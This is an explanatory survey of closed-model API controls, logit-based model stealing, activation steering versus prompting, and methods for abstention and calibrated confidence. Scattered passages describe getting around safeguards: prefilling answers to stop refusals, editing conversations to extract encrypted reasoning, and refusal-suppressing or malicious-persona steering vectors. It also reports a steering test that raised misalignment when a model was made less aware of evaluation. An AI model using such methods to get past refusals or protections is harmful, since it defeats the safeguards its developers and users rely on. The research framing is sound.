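According to its Gemini API release notes, Google (2026) deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on 21 July 2026, the day it released Gemini 3.6 Flash. It released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October. *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, Google's Japanese guide to model configuration, lists all three settings as unsupported on the latest general-purpose Gemini models. It also lists candidate count, the number of answers one request returns, as unsupported, so getting ten answers takes ten requests. The change is easy to miss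 because Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the old settings instead of rejecting them, as the software developer Schmalbach points out in a blog post. For example, a program that sets the temperature to 0 still runs, but the setting has no effect.

Log-probabilities disappeared from Gemini more abruptly. Google's tutorial *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* shows how to use them with Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to a user's report in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, they also worked on the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until one day the API began returning an error. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). The reply was that the API was working as intended and that 3.x models no longer return log-probabilities. Neither thread covers Gemini 4, but log-probabilities are probably still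 missing there, because Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) describe the capabilities of Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen at length without mentioning them.

| Control or output | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | No. GPT-6 Sol and Luna allow them at effort "none" | None listed | Probably not, as on Gemini 3 |
| Temperature and top-p | No. GPT-6 Sol and Luna allow them at effort "none" | No | No |
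| Logit bias (a number the user adds to a token's logit) | In OpenAI's API reference, but support varies by model | None listed | None listed |
| Prefilled answer | No setting listed | Error | Probably an error, as on Gemini 3.6 |
| Raw reasoning | Encrypted | Encrypted, with summaries on request | Probably encrypted, as on Gemini 3 |
| Fine-tuning | Not mentioned in the GPT-6 guide | Not among the settings in the guide | Not in the launch notes. Available for Gemini 3.8 Flash |
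| Activations | No | No | No |

OpenAI's API reference, *Create chat completion*, still describes log-probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, with a warning that support differs between models. Users have found differences that no document explained. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported that GPT-5.1 returned up to five candidates per position, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4 gave a server error once the request asked for two. Another user later got 20 candidates from GPT-5.4 but the same error from GPT-5.4-mini. These reports are informal and cover older models, but they are a good reason to send a test request before building anything on an optional field.

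OpenAI's GPT-6 guide also advertises "mid-turn steering", which lets a user send further written instructions while the model is still working. This feature is unrelated to steering vectors.

### Stated reasons and likely ones

Anthropic's API returns the model's reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks", which the user sends back with each new message so that the model can pick up where it left off. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the encryption is meant to prevent distillation, which means training another model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reasoning text is especially valuable for this. Users could still get Claude to print the decrypted reasoning by editing the earlier conversation, so the API checks that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2, but only to accounts created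 since 31 August 2026 on several slightly older models.

A thinking block from Fable 5.2 also works only in the account that produced it or one linked to it. Anthropic says this rule keeps a leaked transcript from exposing private information in the reasoning and makes harvested transcripts less useful to distillers whose accounts it has banned. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* describes a new refusal category for requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning in the answer.

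Anthropic gives no reason in these documents for dropping prefills and sampling settings. They may fit badly with a model that reasons first, since a prefilled answer would begin before the reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 5.5 rejects both even when users turn off the reasoning before an answer. Safety may be another reason. Anthropic's advice on replacing prefills has an entry for avoiding unwanted refusals, so some users evidently wrote the start of an answer to stop the model from declining, and the same method would work on refusals that Anthropic wants to keep.

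Google may have deprecated the temperature setting to protect output quality. The *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warns that a temperature below 1.0 can cause looping or worse performance, particularly in complex mathematical and reasoning tasks. Google did not give this as the reason for the later deprecation, though the warning is consistent with that motive.

OpenAI's guide gives no reason for withholding log-probabilities, and neither does the reply on Google's forum. Distillation is a plausible guess here too, because the probabilities of 20 candidate tokens tell a copyist more than the one token the model chose. Another guess is that log-probabilities mean less once a model reasons before answering. Write $r$ for the reasoning, $x$ for the question and $y$ for the answer. Then:

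$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

An API that returned log-probabilities for the visible answer would give $p(y \mid x, r)$ only for the one reasoning text $r$ that the model wrote. If that reasoning ended with "so the answer is Darwin", the token "Darwin" would have a probability close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

### What logits reveal about internals

Providers also have a security reason to restrict logits, which dates from 2024. Write $h$ for the final layer's activation, a list of $d$ numbers, and $W_U$ for the output matrix that turns it into logits:

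$$u = h W_U$$

The vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the activation has values. Llama 3.1 405B computes about 128,000 logits from 16,384 values, so the logits can't vary independently. The logit vectors from any number of prompts all lie in a space of at most $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is the number of values in the activation.

A toy model shows how this reveals the internals. Suppose the final activation is $(a, b)$ and the vocabulary has four tokens, with logits $a$, $b$, $a + b$ and $2a - b$. An outsider who sees only the logits would notice after a few prompts that the third is always the sum of the first two, and that the fourth is always twice the first minus the second. Two of the four numbers are redundant, so the hidden activation has two dimensions. If an outsider stacks many logit vectors into a matrix, its rank (the number of independent rows) stops growing at $d$.

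In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this argument to closed models. For under $20 in queries, they recovered the whole output matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found activation sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. They also determined the exact size for GPT-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its full matrix would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google responded by changing their APIs to make the attack harder.

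Even complete logits have a limit as a window on the model. For any invertible $d \times d$ matrix $A$:

$$h W_U = (hA)(A^{-1} W_U)$$

A model with activations $hA$ and output matrix $A^{-1}W_U$ would produce the same logits, so an outsider can't use the logits to tell the two models apart. In the toy model, the activation could just as well be $(a + b, b)$. An outsider can recover the final layer only up to an unknown linear map, which may mix its coordinates.

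That mixture would not matter much for a linear probe, because different probe weights would give the same result after the mixing. Someone who received all 128,000 logits could in effect train a truth probe on the final layer without the model's weights. But according to the API reference, the API returns at most 20 candidates per position, and GPT-6 Astra returns none. The final layer is also not always the best one to read; Li and colleagues' best truth probe used a middle layer. Recovering a middle layer from the logits would mean undoing the attention and MLP steps in between, which requires the model's weights. Knowing $W_U$ could help an outsider read $h$, but it gives them no way to change it.

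### Borrowed vectors, logit bias and prefills

A steering vector computed on an open-weight model would be in the wrong coordinates for a closed one, even if the API had a field for it. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no preferred set of axes. Rotating every vector in it and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A model's axes depend on its random starting weights and its training.

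In the toy example of difference-of-means steering, the truthful direction was (2, 0). A second model might hold the same information with the coordinates swapped, making its truthful direction (0, 2). Adding (2, 0) to that model would change something unrelated to truth. With thousands of coordinates, a vector taken from another model would point in an effectively arbitrary direction, and Li and colleagues found that a random direction did almost nothing for truthfulness. The two models' activations may also have different numbers of coordinates, in which case the vector can't be added at all.

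A researcher cannot learn to translate between the two sets of coordinates by running the same texts through both models and fitting a map between their activations, because the API does not return the closed model's activations.

Logit bias comes closest to an edit that an API user can make. The user supplies a number $b_i$ between −100 and 100 for chosen tokens, and the server adds it to their logits before sampling. At temperature 1, this changes the probabilities to:

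$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\, e^{b_i}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{b_j}}$$

In the earlier example of words that follow "So long and thanks for", adding a bias of 1 to "the" raises its probability from 0.33 to 0.57 and lowers the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.28.

If we ignore the final normalisation, steering after the last layer is the same as applying a logit bias to the whole vocabulary. Adding a vector $v$ to the final activation $h$ gives $(h + v)W_U = hW_U + vW_U$, and $vW_U$ is a fixed list with one number per token. In the four-token model, adding (1, 0) to the activation adds 1, 0, 1 and 2 to the four logits, whatever the prompt.

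Steering at a middle layer has no such equivalent. The added vector passes through attention and MLPs, which respond differently in different contexts, so its effect on the logits changes from one token to the next, while a logit bias stays the same. If a model wrongly favours "Seattle" as the capital of Washington State, a bias of −100 on the token for "Seattle" would remove that mistake, but it would also stop the model from naming Seattle as the state's largest city. Logit bias can restrict an answer to "yes" or "no", but it can't make a model more truthful in general.

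Prefills act earlier, because the model computes activations from the prefilled words. Like any other part of the prompt, they change activations only indirectly. Anthropic's replacements for prefills all use the ordinary prompt or a required output format.

Encrypted reasoning blocks, which users pass from one request to the next, don't allow activation edits either, because users can't meaningfully edit them without the key. Google calls the Gemini 3 version thought signatures and describes them as encrypted representations of the model's internal thought process. Users must return these signatures exactly as they received them.

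### The non-surjectivity result

The remaining ways of influencing a closed model at run time all send it tokens, whether as a system prompt, a question or a set of worked examples. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under certain assumptions, no prompt produces exactly the activations that steering would.

A function is surjective if every point in its target space is the output for some input. Here the inputs are prompts, and the output is the residual stream at a chosen layer and position. The space of possible activations is continuous, but prompts have a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them and they reach only finitely many points. Mishra and colleagues call every other point a hole, and ask whether steering moves activations into these holes.

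They define steering as adding the same vector at every position, so that the steered activation at position $i$ is:

$$\tilde r_i = F(\tilde r_{<i}, \tilde s_i; \Theta) + \lambda v$$

The function $F$ is the model's normal computation, $\tilde r_{<i}$ are the steered activations at earlier positions, $\tilde s_i$ is the current token, $\Theta$ stands for the weights, and $\lambda$ is the strength.

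The toy example from difference-of-means steering shows what usually happens. Its four prompts had activations (3, 0), (1, 2), (0, 2) and (0, 0), and the vector was (2, 0). At full strength, steering moves them to (5, 0), (3, 2), (2, 2) and (2, 0). None of these matches an original activation, so if these four were the only possible prompts, no prompt could produce any of them.

The four-point example proves nothing about a real model, which has far more reachable points, and an edit might hit one by accident. The proof rules this out with a fact about real-analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series around every point. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, the set of points where it equals zero has no volume. For instance, $x^2 - 1$ is zero only at 1 and −1, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being either.

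Mishra and colleagues apply this to the squared distance between a steered activation from one prompt and the ordinary activation of another:

$$g = \|r'_k - \tilde r_i\|^2$$

The two activations match exactly when $g = 0$. Nikolaou and colleagues showed earlier that a transformer's activations are real-analytic in its weights if its MLPs use suitable functions, such as GELU or tanh, so $g$ is real-analytic too. Finding one setting of the weights where $g$ is not zero is then enough to show that a match has probability zero.

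Their first theorem covers a random steering vector in a model with random weights. Setting the vector to zero turns $g$ into the distance between two unsteered activations, which Nikolaou and colleagues had already shown is not always zero. To extend the theorem to trained models, Mishra and colleagues rely on another result from Nikolaou and colleagues, that a finite number of training steps preserves the property the argument depends on.

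Real steering vectors aren't random either, since a difference-of-means vector comes from the same weights as the activations it modifies. A second theorem shows that this shared origin doesn't make matches more likely, provided each class has at least two examples. With one example in each class, a match is easy to construct. In the toy model, a vector built only from (3, 0) and (0, 2) is (3, −2), and adding it to (0, 2) gives (3, 0), which a prompt can produce. The theorem therefore covers contrastive activation addition but not Activation Addition, which uses a single pair.

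Someone could also choose a vector to produce a match at one position, but the last theorem shows that the match almost surely fails at the next. A prompt could imitate steering through a whole answer only if a probability-zero coincidence occurred at every token.

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matches in three small chat models. The Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models have about a billion parameters each, and the Qwen 2.5 model has half a billion. They used one vector that controls refusal and another that gives the model a malicious persona, with ten prompts for each. Their search algorithm, SipIt, takes a sequence of activations and tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the first activation. It then keeps that token and moves to the next position.

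SipIt recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations in every model. With steered activations, it failed at the first token every time because no token produced an activation close to the target. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position anyway, they usually recovered the original prompt word for word, even at high steering strengths. Feeding that prompt to the model produced unsteered answers. Steering had moved the activations away from those of the original prompt without bringing them closer to those of any other prompt.

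SipIt assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, so a second test tried longer prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers put between 1 and 64 example exchanges before the question, each showing the behaviour that steering produces. At 32 to 64 examples the model often behaved as if steered, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples, and the distance grew with the number of examples. Part of this distance may come from the longer context, which changes activations in many ways unrelated to steering. The test still shows that a prompt can produce a similar behaviour through different internal states. Other attempts, including automatic prompt optimisation, also failed to reproduce the steered activations.

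The theorem excludes identical internal states but not similar behaviour, which is what most users want. In a comparison of seven models, a text-only method's success rate at overcoming refusals was within two percentage points of steering's on four of them. On a model that its developers had trained specifically to resist such manipulation, the text-only method never worked, while steering worked 91% of the time. So a steering result on an open-weight model is weak evidence about what a prompt can or cannot do to a closed one.

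Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that near matches are also an open question. A prompt that brought the activations very close to the steered ones might work just as well in practice. The token string in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, which made a model answer in German, came close to doing this for one easy behaviour.

The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, while computers store them with limited precision. A vector of 16,384 numbers at 16 bits each has $2^{262{,}144}$ possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are more possible prompts of 15,500 tokens than that, and Claude Fable 5.2 accepts a million tokens. Some long prompts in a model of this size must therefore share an activation at a given position, which almost never happens under the exact theory. This doesn't show that any prompt produces a steered activation, and the tests gave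 the same result on a model compressed to 4-bit numbers. But for models run at limited precision, the evidence against exact matches is experimental and comes from models of about a billion parameters or fewer.

### A barrier in the interface

A closed model's developer can make the activation edits that API users can't. Mishra and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic steered Claude 4.5 to be less aware that it was being evaluated. Unsafe responses, which had been close to zero in standard tests, became more common, and one steering vector produced a misalignment rate of 8%.

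A provider could let customers edit activations too. The request would need fields for a layer, a vector and a strength, and customers would need a way to get vectors in the model's activation space. The provider could also compute the vectors itself and offer a short list of them, each with a strength setting, so that customers could steer the model without seeing its activations. Running a separate edit for each customer would complicate servers that process many requests at once.

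The more likely obstacles are misuse and copying, though this is a guess because the providers' documents don't discuss the idea. A customer who could add any vector could add one that suppresses refusals, and the 91% figure suggests that training a model to resist manipulation by text would not prevent this. Access to activations would probably also help someone copy the model through distillation, and Anthropic already encrypts reasoning text to guard against this. Offering only vetted vectors would avoid most of both problems.

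Providers are currently removing more controls than they are adding. Google published a tutorial on log-probabilities, then withdrew access to them within one generation of models, and at least one user learned of the change from an error message. A confidence check that relies on an optional API field is therefore safer with a fallback that needs only text.

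## Steering a closed model with prompts and fine-tuning

An API user who wants a closed model to make fewer false claims, hedge more or decline more often can prompt it to do so, choose among several answers, or pay the provider to fine-tune it. The user can't apply steering vectors, but prompts have often matched or beaten them in direct comparisons on open-weight models. A bigger problem is that a prompt can easily make a model decline more often without making it better at choosing which questions to decline.

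### Prompts against steering vectors

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried to make two Gemma 2 chat models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to ordinary requests. They used 500 concepts. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the researchers put it before the request. For each steering vector, they tried 14 strengths, chose the best one using half of the requests and scored it on the other half.

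An AI judge gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, addressing the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that includes the concept but ignores the request scores zero.

| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning that learns small changes to activations | 0.741 |
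| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a single direction learned by gradient descent | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |
| Probe weights used as a direction | 0.098 |

The prompt's score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1's score did not improve. Later work disputes parts of the ranking. For example, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues from tests on the 9-billion-parameter model that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

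Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked at how a prompt changes a model's activations. The change was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They built a method that sets the strength separately at each token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,v$$

Here $\lambda$ is a small trained function of the activation $h$. When applied at every layer and trained to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations, the method beat prompting on AxBench, by 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller Gemma model and by 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger one (both at layer 20). On formatting instructions, prompting beat every steering method on two of four models. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of these instructions with a prompt, 71.9% with the best steering method, and 93.1% with both together. Because the method learns by imitating a prompt,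 it needs a prompt that already works.

Whether steering or prompting works better also depends on the type of behaviour. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting Llama 3.1 8B. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. A plausible explanation is that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't bring in knowledge about a person that the context hasn't activated. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that scores generally varied more between steering vectors than between prompts.

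None of these results directly concerns truthfulness. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested steering for truthfulness on a closed model, a version of Gemini 1.5, and found that optimised steering vectors no longer beat prompting on TruthfulQA.

Defenders of steering reply that such comparisons assume a suitable prompt exists and that the model follows it. The strongest argument for steering comes from cases where one of these assumptions fails, such as the model that kept refusing despite every text-only attempt to overcome its refusals but complied 91% of the time when steered. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used an honesty vector to counteract system prompts that told a model to misbehave. In Among Us, a game in which impostors win by deceiving the other players, the impostors' win rate fell from 51% to 5% with one version of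 the method and to 20% with another.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that a Gemma 3 and a Llama 3.2 model often dropped correct answers under pressure from the user, and that steering their attention heads prevented this more effectively than a system prompt to "stay truthful". An API user whose model does this can't steer its attention heads, so the practical alternatives are to fine-tune it, switch models or check its output.

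### The options in order of cost

The first four options in the table need only text access, while the last needs a fine-tuning service from the provider.

| Option | What it can change | What it cannot change | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Tone, hedging and how often the model declines | What the model knows | Run the same questions with and without it |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Format, and which kinds of question the model declines | What the model knows, beyond the facts in the examples | Vary the choice and order of the examples |
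| Automatic prompt search | Anything a prompt can change | Behaviour that no prompt produces | Score the winning prompt on questions the search did not use |
| Several answers, one chosen | Which answer the user sees, if any | Mistakes the model makes every time | Count right, wrong and declined answers, and calls per question |
| Provider-run fine-tuning | Default behaviour, without a long prompt | Little that the training examples don't cover | Use topics outside the training data, and check unrelated abilities |

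Testing abstention takes more than counting how often the model declines. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, let the model answer or decline, and then ask for its best guess on every question it declined. This shows which of the withheld answers would have been wrong. They summarise the result as

$$J = \Pr(\text{decline} \mid \text{wrong}) - \Pr(\text{decline} \mid \text{right})$$

$J$ is 1 when the model declines exactly what it should and 0 when it declines at random. For a yes-or-no decision like this one, AUROC equals $(1 + J)/2$, so a $J$ of 0 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5.

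The same formula works for hedging if the tester marks each answer as hedged or plain. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and, after an instruction to be careful, adds "I may be mistaken" to 30 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. It hedges half the time, but $J$ is 20/40 − 30/60 = 0. The answers sound more honest, but a reader who trusts only the plain ones will still be wrong 40% of the time, the same as before the instruction.

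### Instructions to decline

Zong and colleagues compared two prompts on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects. One simply tells the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The other, I-CALM, asks for a confidence score, states payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining, and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not assuming things without evidence. The table converts their coverage and error rates into answers per 100 questions, rounded to whole numbers.

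| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 45 | 52 | 3 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" instruction | 23 | 6 | 71 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 56 | 44 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" instruction | 48 | 23 | 30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 48 | 23 | 29 | 0.38 |
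| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 31 | 66 | 4 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" instruction | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 22 | 23 | 55 | 0.49 |

The plain instruction removed almost nine in ten of GPT-5 mini's wrong answers, but also half of its right ones. Llama 3 8B stopped answering under the same instruction. With I-CALM, the longer prompt, Llama answered 45 questions and chose them much better, so I-CALM helped most where the plain instruction had failed completely. On Gemini, users would see almost no difference between the two prompts. I-CALM's higher $J$ there comes mostly from forced guesses, which users would never see.

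For GPT-5 mini, the better prompt depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. If a wrong answer cancels out a right one, both prompts earn about 16 points per 100 questions. If the penalty is larger, the plain instruction scores higher. GPT-5 mini also did poorly under I-CALM's own payoffs, earning about 34 points per 100 questions when declining every question would have earned 40. The model evidently doesn't calculate which option earns the most points. In another test, a refusal earned 40 points and a correct answer earned 1, yet GPT-5 mini gave about two-thirds of the correct answers it was capable of.

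Models also differ widely in how they respond to an instruction. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on made-up species of microbes, with "NA" as an allowed reply. GPT-5 nano invented an answer 0.5% of the time, and Llama 3.2 3B 92% of the time.

Models can also choose an option to decline for reasons that have little to do with doubt. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) collected two-choice questions on which models picked "Unknown" when the prompt offered it. Without that option, the models got about 66% of these questions right, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked why they had declined, they answered that the question was unanswerable at least 94.6% of the time. A model's explanation for declining is therefore poor evidence that it had a good reason.

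Larger models are not necessarily better at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found almost no difference in abstention between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, and extra reasoning made abstention worse even though it improved accuracy.

### Stating how sure the model must be

A more precise instruction names a threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes "Answer only if you are > t confident", followed by the scoring rule that makes this the best policy. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering pays when

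$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, when } p > t.$$

At a threshold of 0.75, for instance, a mistake costs 3 points.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) stated an equivalent rule to four frontier models of late 2025 and tested them on 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. With a penalty of 1 point per mistake, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gained less. All four models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but still far too few. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question.

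Smaller models may not follow the threshold at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. A higher threshold should make models decline more often, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by less than one percentage point with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

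Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because on average the models almost ignored the threshold even when Moon told them how likely a candidate answer was to be correct. Asked whether to give that answer, they averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The models barely declined more often as the stated penalty for a mistake rose from 0.1 to 100 points, even when the prompt told them to use their own confidence to decide. This seems to conflict with Kalai and colleagues' results. Wording may explain part of the difference. Kalai and colleagues mostly described a reward for declining, and Zong and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded far more to such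 a reward than to a penalty. But Kalai and colleagues also saw similar performance in a small check that used penalties.

Wang and colleagues then used a program, rather than the models themselves, to discard answers whose stated confidence fell below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised GPT-5 mini's average score at high penalties from −0.54 to −0.09 on a normalised scale. It helped all ten models, but every score stayed below zero because the stated confidences were too high. A developer who needs a particular error rate should therefore apply the cut-off in code, after calibrating the confidence scores.

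### Worked examples and prompt search

Worked examples use more tokens per request, but can show a boundary that is hard to describe. In the tests of inference-time intervention, example answers in the prompt improved LLaMA-7B's truthfulness score more than steering did. For abstention, the examples should probably include both questions the model answers and ones it declines, since a list of only refusals encourages more refusals. A sensible way to choose them is to run the model on questions with known answers and write refusals only for those it usually gets wrong. Ostermann and colleagues warn that results can depend on the order of the examples and the phrasing of the prompt, so a single run is a weak test.

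Automatic prompt search exploits this sensitivity to wording. A program, often another language model, writes many versions of a prompt, scores each on a set of labelled questions and keeps the best. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a small example. The researchers told models to decline to answer when their confidence was below a stated threshold, but in one model the threshold had no statistically significant effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote 20 paraphrases of the prompt used for GPT-4o, and 13 of them made that model decline more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%.

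A prompt search optimizes its score, so a score that rewards declining would lead it to pick something like Moon's "I abstain" line, which changes the number of refusals and little else. A better score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts a penalty for each wrong one based on the harm it does, such as 3 points.

### Choosing between two answers

Kalai and colleagues also tested a method that calls the model three times per question. The model answers twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise, the system declines to answer. The table shows the results per 100 SimpleQA questions when the prompt stated no scoring rule, calculated from the average scores Kalai and colleagues reported.

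| Model | Right, wrong, declined with one answer | Right, wrong, declined with two answers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, 28, 1 | 61, 9, 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49, 44, 7 | 42, 14, 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49, 47, 4 | 36, 15, 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 30, 33 | 34, 20, 46 |

GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones. That is a much better trade-off than GPT-5 mini achieved with the plain "I don't know" instruction, although the questions and models differ. The method mainly filters out wrong answers and does little to help the model find right ones. When the prompt forbade declining and the model had to pick the better of its two answers, accuracy rose by only one or two points.

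### Fine-tuning for honest uncertainty

Training can reward a model directly for stating its uncertainty accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a method called RLCR, or reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. With RLCR, the model gives an answer and a confidence $q$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward as follows, with $Y = 1$ for a correct answer and $Y = 0$ for a wrong one:

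$$R = Y - (q - Y)^2$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score of a single answer. A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

This is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by reporting its true chance of being right, and it also gains by choosing answers that are more likely to be right.

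The choice of scoring rule matters. A logarithmic rule also rewards honest probabilities, but it would change the expected reward to

$$p + p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

Under the logarithmic rule, a model that gives an answer with a 30% chance of being right and states that confidence honestly receives an average reward of about −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence receives 0, so the model scores higher by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports this collapse on a toy task. With the logarithmic rule, the model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, reaching perfect calibration and 0% accuracy. With the Brier rule, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an expected calibration error of 0.02.

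Other methods train the model to decide when to decline. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) penalized mistakes during training and let the model say "I don't know". On one logic puzzle, wrong answers fell from 62.5% without a penalty to 4.7% with a penalty of 1. In 44 refusals examined, models trained with low penalties tended to say they needed more time, while those trained with high penalties more often called the problem difficult. These explanations didn't show which refusals were justified, because the wording was similar whether a refusal had avoided a mistake or withheld an answer that models trained with lower penalties often got right.

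Training one model to follow any threshold a user might state is harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) attempts this by putting the target in the prompt and setting the penalty to match. Moon trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on examples with stated thresholds, but the model didn't consistently follow thresholds it hadn't seen. Adding one line to the prompt also made it stop declining to answer. A version trained on four thresholds instead of two answered less often as the threshold rose, but its decisions often didn't match the rule used to train it.

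Using RLCR as designed requires reinforcement learning with a custom reward. On a closed model, only the developer can do this, or a customer whose provider sells it as a service. Ordinary fine-tuning services train on examples instead of rewards, and even these are available for few of the newest closed models. Google offers one for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A customer with example-based fine-tuning could approximate the same goal. They would ask the model each training question ten times, grade the answers, and write a target answer that states how often the model was right. If it got a question right seven times, the target would say "about 70% sure." These labels describe the model before training, so the customer should measure calibration again afterwards, on topics the training set didn't cover.

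## Asking the model how sure it is

A customer who can't fine-tune a closed model can still ask it how likely its answer is to be correct. Researchers call the reply verbalised confidence. Getting it takes one or two calls and doesn't require log-probabilities.

Early results were mixed. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that chat models could state probabilities that were better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong, Hu and colleagues reported in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024) that the stated numbers were often too high. Much of the later work changes how the user asks for the model's confidence.

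### Five formats

The table applies five formats to one question, "What is the capital of Washington State?" The replies are invented.

| Format | Instruction | Reply | Parsed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | "Give your answer, then the chance from 0 to 100 that it is right." | Olympia, 95 | Olympia, 0.95 |
| TopK, here with K = 2 | "Give your two best guesses, each with its probability." | Olympia 0.90, Seattle 0.20 | Olympia, 0.90 |
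| Verbalised probability distribution (VPD) | "List the possible answers and 'None of the above', with probabilities that sum to 1." | Olympia 0.80, Seattle 0.15, None of the above 0.05 | Olympia, 0.80 |
| Hedging words | "Answer, and say in words how sure you are." | "It's probably Olympia." | Olympia, 0.70 from a lookup table |
| Separate check | In a new request with the question and the answer "Olympia": "Is this correct, incorrect, or are you not sure?" | Correct | Olympia, 1.0 |

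A model asked for a single confidence number can give it after answering, as a rating of that answer, or before answering, as a forecast of whether it will succeed.

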